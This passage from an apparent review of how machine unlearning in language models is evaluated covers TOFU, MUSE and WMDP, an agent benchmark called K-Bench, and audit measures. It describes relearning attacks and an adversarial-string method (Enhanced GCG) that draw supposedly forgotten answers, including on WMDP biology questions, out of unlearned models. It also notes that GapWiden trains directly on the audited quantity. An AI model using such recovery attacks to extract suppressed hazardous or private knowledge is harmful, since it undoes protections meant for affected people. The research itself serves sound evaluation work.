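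Gupta and colleagues also conclude that the prompt-based methods collapse on larger requests. ICUL's forget quality fell from 0.405 with 40 questions to 0.006 with 400, and SPUL's fell from 0.266 to 0.001. But the same gap from the retrained model gives a lower forget quality when there are more questions. By TOFU's formula, ICUL's scores correspond to a gap of about 0.20 with 40 questions and 0.12 with 400, so it may have come closer to the retrained model on the larger request. All four methods that change weights still passed with 400 questions.

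### Tests that teach the answers

A test can also make unlearning look less effective than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, argue that some attacks add information to the model, which evaluators then count as recovered.

In one experiment, Phi-1.5 was trained on up to 500 of 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in TOFU. Phi-1.5 came out before TOFU, so it had never seen these authors, yet its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Something about the questions must have helped it pick the right options, perhaps a pattern in how they were written. A relearning test with these questions could therefore make it look as though a model had regained knowledge it never had.

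Prompts can carry information too. One automated attack, Enhanced GCG, searches for a string of 100 tokens that draws out forgotten answers when placed before each question. In an earlier test it had raised accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to nearly 55%. Feng and colleagues compared the information in the string with the information in the answers:

string: 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

answers: 1,300 × log₂ 4 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

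The string could in principle contain all the answers it drew out. This is only an upper limit, because the search used fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the answers to any others.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues further supports the argument. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it had memorized the answers, then used seven questions to find a string that worked on this model. Adding the string to the questions raised the accuracy of the original Llama, which had not had this training, from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string carried knowledge from the trained model to the original. The string may also have helped the original model use knowledge it already had, since that model scored well above chance without it.

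The way a test scores multiple-choice answers matters as well. Software can compare the probabilities of the letters A to D after showing the model all four options. Alternatively, it can leave the options out and compare the average log-probability of each answer's text:

score(a) = (1/|a|) log p(a | question)

where |a| is the answer's length in tokens. A model might choose the letter next to "Skerrow" but give the word a low probability when asked where Orla Venn grew up. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning tended to restore accuracy on letters but not on text, particularly after NPO. Enhanced GCG's results also depended on the format: accuracy was 53.9% by letters but 26.3% when the model had to write the answer.

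Two principles have been proposed for testing unlearning. *Minimal information injection* means that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible, and the proposal suggests reporting a budget for the added information. *Downstream task awareness* means that a test should cover the ways people will use the model, so results should include several answer formats.

Relearning tests need a control model that never learned the facts but receives the same fine-tuning. Suppose fine-tuning raises an unlearned model's accuracy from 30% to 60% and the control's from 25% to 40%. The unlearned model has gained 30 points, but only its 20-point lead over the control is evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. Deeb and Roger ran such a control for the birthdays they invented, but for facts from the main training run, usually no such model exists.

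Fine-tuning on very few examples can show whether knowledge survived unlearning. Feng and colleagues cite a result in which fine-tuning on five retained examples raised an RMU model's score on WMDP biology from 29.9% to 62.4%, against 64.4% before unlearning. Five examples can teach a model very little about more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge needed to answer them must have survived. However, a multiple-choice score does not establish that the model could also explain the material.

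### Shared code and tests of the metrics

Some disagreements between studies come from differences in code and settings. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) introduced a shared library for running methods and benchmarks under the same conditions, and compared eight methods on ten metrics. Its developers also released the models so that others can test new metrics on them. Yu and colleagues count 13 unlearning algorithms and 16 metrics in the library, across TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

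The project also evaluates the metrics themselves. A faithful metric should separate models that have the knowledge from models that do not, and a robust one should still do so after changes such as further fine-tuning. Gupta and colleagues, who used the library, report that this evaluation found no metric that was both faithful and robust.

Shared code makes results easier to compare, but it can also spread mistakes. Yu and colleagues found that the loss in the library's version of the UNDIAL method differed from the published loss by more than 100% on all three of their models. They traced the difference to a token-masking bug, which they fixed for their own tests. Default settings can also mislead, as SimNPO's poor result in the BLADE comparison suggests.

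### Forgetting in an agent

TOFU and MUSE test models with direct questions, but many companies now run models as agents, which reason in steps, call tools and read the results. In September 2026, Yu and colleagues released K-Bench to test unlearning in this setting. They invented 5,000 people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and chose 1,000 to be forgotten. In each experiment, they put these details in the model's weights, in its prompt or in a store that the agent could search.

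They then read the agent's reasoning, tool requests, tool results, retrieved passages, final answer and a summary that they asked for afterwards. A question counted as leaked if the detail appeared in any of these. Their overall score is

K-Score = (1 − L) × (1 − |ΔR|) × (1 − ΔD)

where L is the leakage about people to forget, ΔR the change in what the agent reveals about people to remember, and ΔD the increase in tasks it fails to complete properly. For instance, a Llama 3.1 8B agent leaked nothing after gradient ascent, but its failure rate rose from 46% to 100%. The last factor is therefore 0.46, and the loss of retained knowledge brings the score down to 0.09.

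The next table gives results for this model when the details were in its weights.

| Model | Recall when asked directly | Multiple-choice accuracy | Leakage from the agent | Failed tasks | K-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 46% | 0.23 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.00 | 100% | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 31% | 0.45 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.07 | 98% | 0.18 |
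| Retrained model | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 63% | 0.67 |

A model trained to answer "I don't know" matches the retrained model on leakage, but the agent hardly works, and the model still picks the right option on 95% of multiple-choice questions. The retrained model scored 11% on multiple choice, well below the 25% expected from guessing. A model without the knowledge therefore does not always score at chance, which WMDP uses as its target.

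Yu and colleagues then ran 20 published methods on three models. None demonstrably removed the details, and in 32 of the 60 combinations the agent failed at least half of its tasks. FLAT ranked first on Llama, RMU on Mistral, and LoKU, which trains adapters, on Qwen. FLAT broke the agent on the other two models. The tests used one random seed, with 200 questions about forgotten people and 200 about remembered people. The Llama agent already failed about half of its tasks before any unlearning. Yu and colleagues had to adapt many of the methods, and they say that the ranking neither confirms nor refutes the original results.

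On Mistral and Qwen, ECO outscored all 20, with K-Scores of 0.91 and 0.92. On Mistral it also beat the retrained model, which scored 0.87. ECO doesn't change the weights, and in this test it had a perfect list of the people to forget. A filter can therefore score well on K-Bench without removing anything from the model, because the benchmark measures whether an agent withholds the right information and still works.

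Checking only the final answer missed many leaks. When the details were in Llama's weights, the answers revealed them for 15% of questions, while the answers and summaries together revealed them for 68%. When the details were in a database, a filter called StaR cut leakage through the answer from 83% to 46%, but the tool results still contained the details for 86% of questions, about the same as without the filter. Whether this matters depends on who can see the tool results.

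When the details were in the prompt or the searchable store, the Llama agent leaked them on 22% to 86% of questions. Tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected none of these leaks because they examine only the weights. The leaks are not a failure of weight-based unlearning, since no change to the model can remove a record from a database. A company that receives a request from Orla Venn must also delete her record from its database.

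### Evidence for the person who asked

Even a good score leaves Venn relying on the company's word. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, published in November, propose a measure of whether a company can provide evidence that it has acted on a request. For each answer, they compare the original model's probabilities with the unlearned model's:

gap = average over tokens of (log p_original − log p_unlearned)

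If the probability of "Skerrow" falls from 0.9 to 0.001, that token's gap is 6.8. Auditability is the chance that a random answer from the forget set has a larger gap than a random answer from the retain set. A score of 1 means the gap separates the two sets perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

In a comparison of eleven methods on TOFU, none did well at all four aims: forgetting, retention, auditability, and preventing outsiders from detecting what was deleted. These aims can conflict, since forgetting the deleted material may also make the model's answers about it look unusual.

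Tiwary and colleagues add two steps, GapWiden and GapVeil. GapWiden trains the unlearned model until the average gap on each forget example reaches 6, while keeping the gap on retained examples near zero. They use GapWiden only where auditability is below 0.95. GapVeil then has the original model draft each reply and rejects any draft whose gap is too large. If a draft includes "Skerrow", the next one must avoid that word.

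With Llama 3 8B and TOFU's largest forget set, the two steps raised average auditability from 0.94 to almost 1 and the retention score from 0.63 to 0.96. On MUSE's news articles, the retention score fell from 0.57 to 0.38. The articles to forget share many names and phrases with the articles to keep, so GapVeil also rejected harmless replies.

The high audit scores are weak evidence of deletion. GapWiden trains directly on the quantity the audit measures, and the company calculates the result itself, using models Venn cannot inspect. More seriously, the replies still come from the original model, whose weights contain everything she asked the company to remove, and the unlearned model serves only as a filter. Tiwary and colleagues also warn that anyone who obtained the weights of either model might use the gap to extract the deleted data, so they advise against using the method as it stands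 for models with public weights.

### What a score can support in law and policy

The value of a benchmark score depends on what the law requires. Where a statute requires a company to remove training data, Bogen and colleagues doubt that suppressing it is enough. No score based on a model's answers can show that the data was removed rather than suppressed, because the model may hold information that the test failed to draw out. A score can be evidence that the data was not removed, provided that the test did not supply the answer and that a model retrained without the data would not have guessed it.

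If the duty is to prevent disclosure, tests of outputs are directly relevant, but they should cover the whole product, including its prompts, tools and databases. The number of questions also limits what a clean result can prove. If a model leaks nothing in n randomly chosen questions, the highest leak rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is about 7.2% for 40 questions and 1.5% for 200. Someone trying to find Venn's home town will not choose questions at random, so the risk from them could be much higher.

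Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers state what kind of user or attacker a method should withstand, including what questions that person may ask, whether they can download or fine-tune the model, and whether they can compare it with an earlier version. They would also reserve "unlearning" for removing the influence of particular training data, and call the blocking of a general topic censorship or alignment. A regulator could ask companies for the same details about users and attackers. A statement that a hosted chatbot did not name Skerrow in its answers to 200 specified questions is much narrower than a claim that the model has forgotten Orla Venn, but an outside examiner could check it.
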